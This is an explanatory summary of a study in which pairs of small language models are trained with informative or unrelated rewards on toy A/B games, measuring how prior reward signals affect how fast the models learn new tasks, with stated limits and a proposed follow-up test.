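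Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, tested whether uninformative rewards affect later learning. He trained pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B on a two-turn game, choosing A or B each turn. One copy received a reward with probability 0.9 for answering "B, then A" and 0.1 for anything else, which corresponds to a grader with $J=0.8$. The other received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. After 64 updates, both copies learned a similar game with new symbols.

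The copies with informative rewards learned the new game faster than those with unrelated rewards in all eight pairs. Their average improvement during the test was 4.0 points larger, although both groups reached about the same level after 16 updates. The copies with unrelated rewards learned about as fast as reference copies that had skipped reward learning, which suggests that informative rewards helped and unrelated ones did little harm. Much of the benefit may have come from practice, since the informative rewards had led those copies to repeat "B, then A" almost every time.

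Schulz removed that difference in a second experiment. Both copies in each of 16 pairs trained on the same prewritten answers and received two rewards per batch of eight. One copy's rewards always went to answers with "B, then A", while the other's went to answers at random. The first copy improved by 8.7 points more on a new three-step task (95 per cent interval 7.7 to 9.5). The choice of which answers to reward therefore affected learning even when the answers were identical.

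These experiments measured how fast a model learns something new, so they don't show how long it keeps behaviour it has already learned. The closest test of a reversal used the new symbols but rewarded the opposite order. When Schulz repeated the first experiment from eight other starting models, the advantage on that task was only 0.6 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 1.8. The models were also small, and the games were artificial. Schulz expects partly random rewards to have an intermediate effect, so that a noisier grader would leave a model slower to learn from later corrections. He has not tested this, because he compared only informative rewards with unrelated ones. He proposes testing the prediction in a real training run by reassigning the rewards at random for a growing share of prompts.
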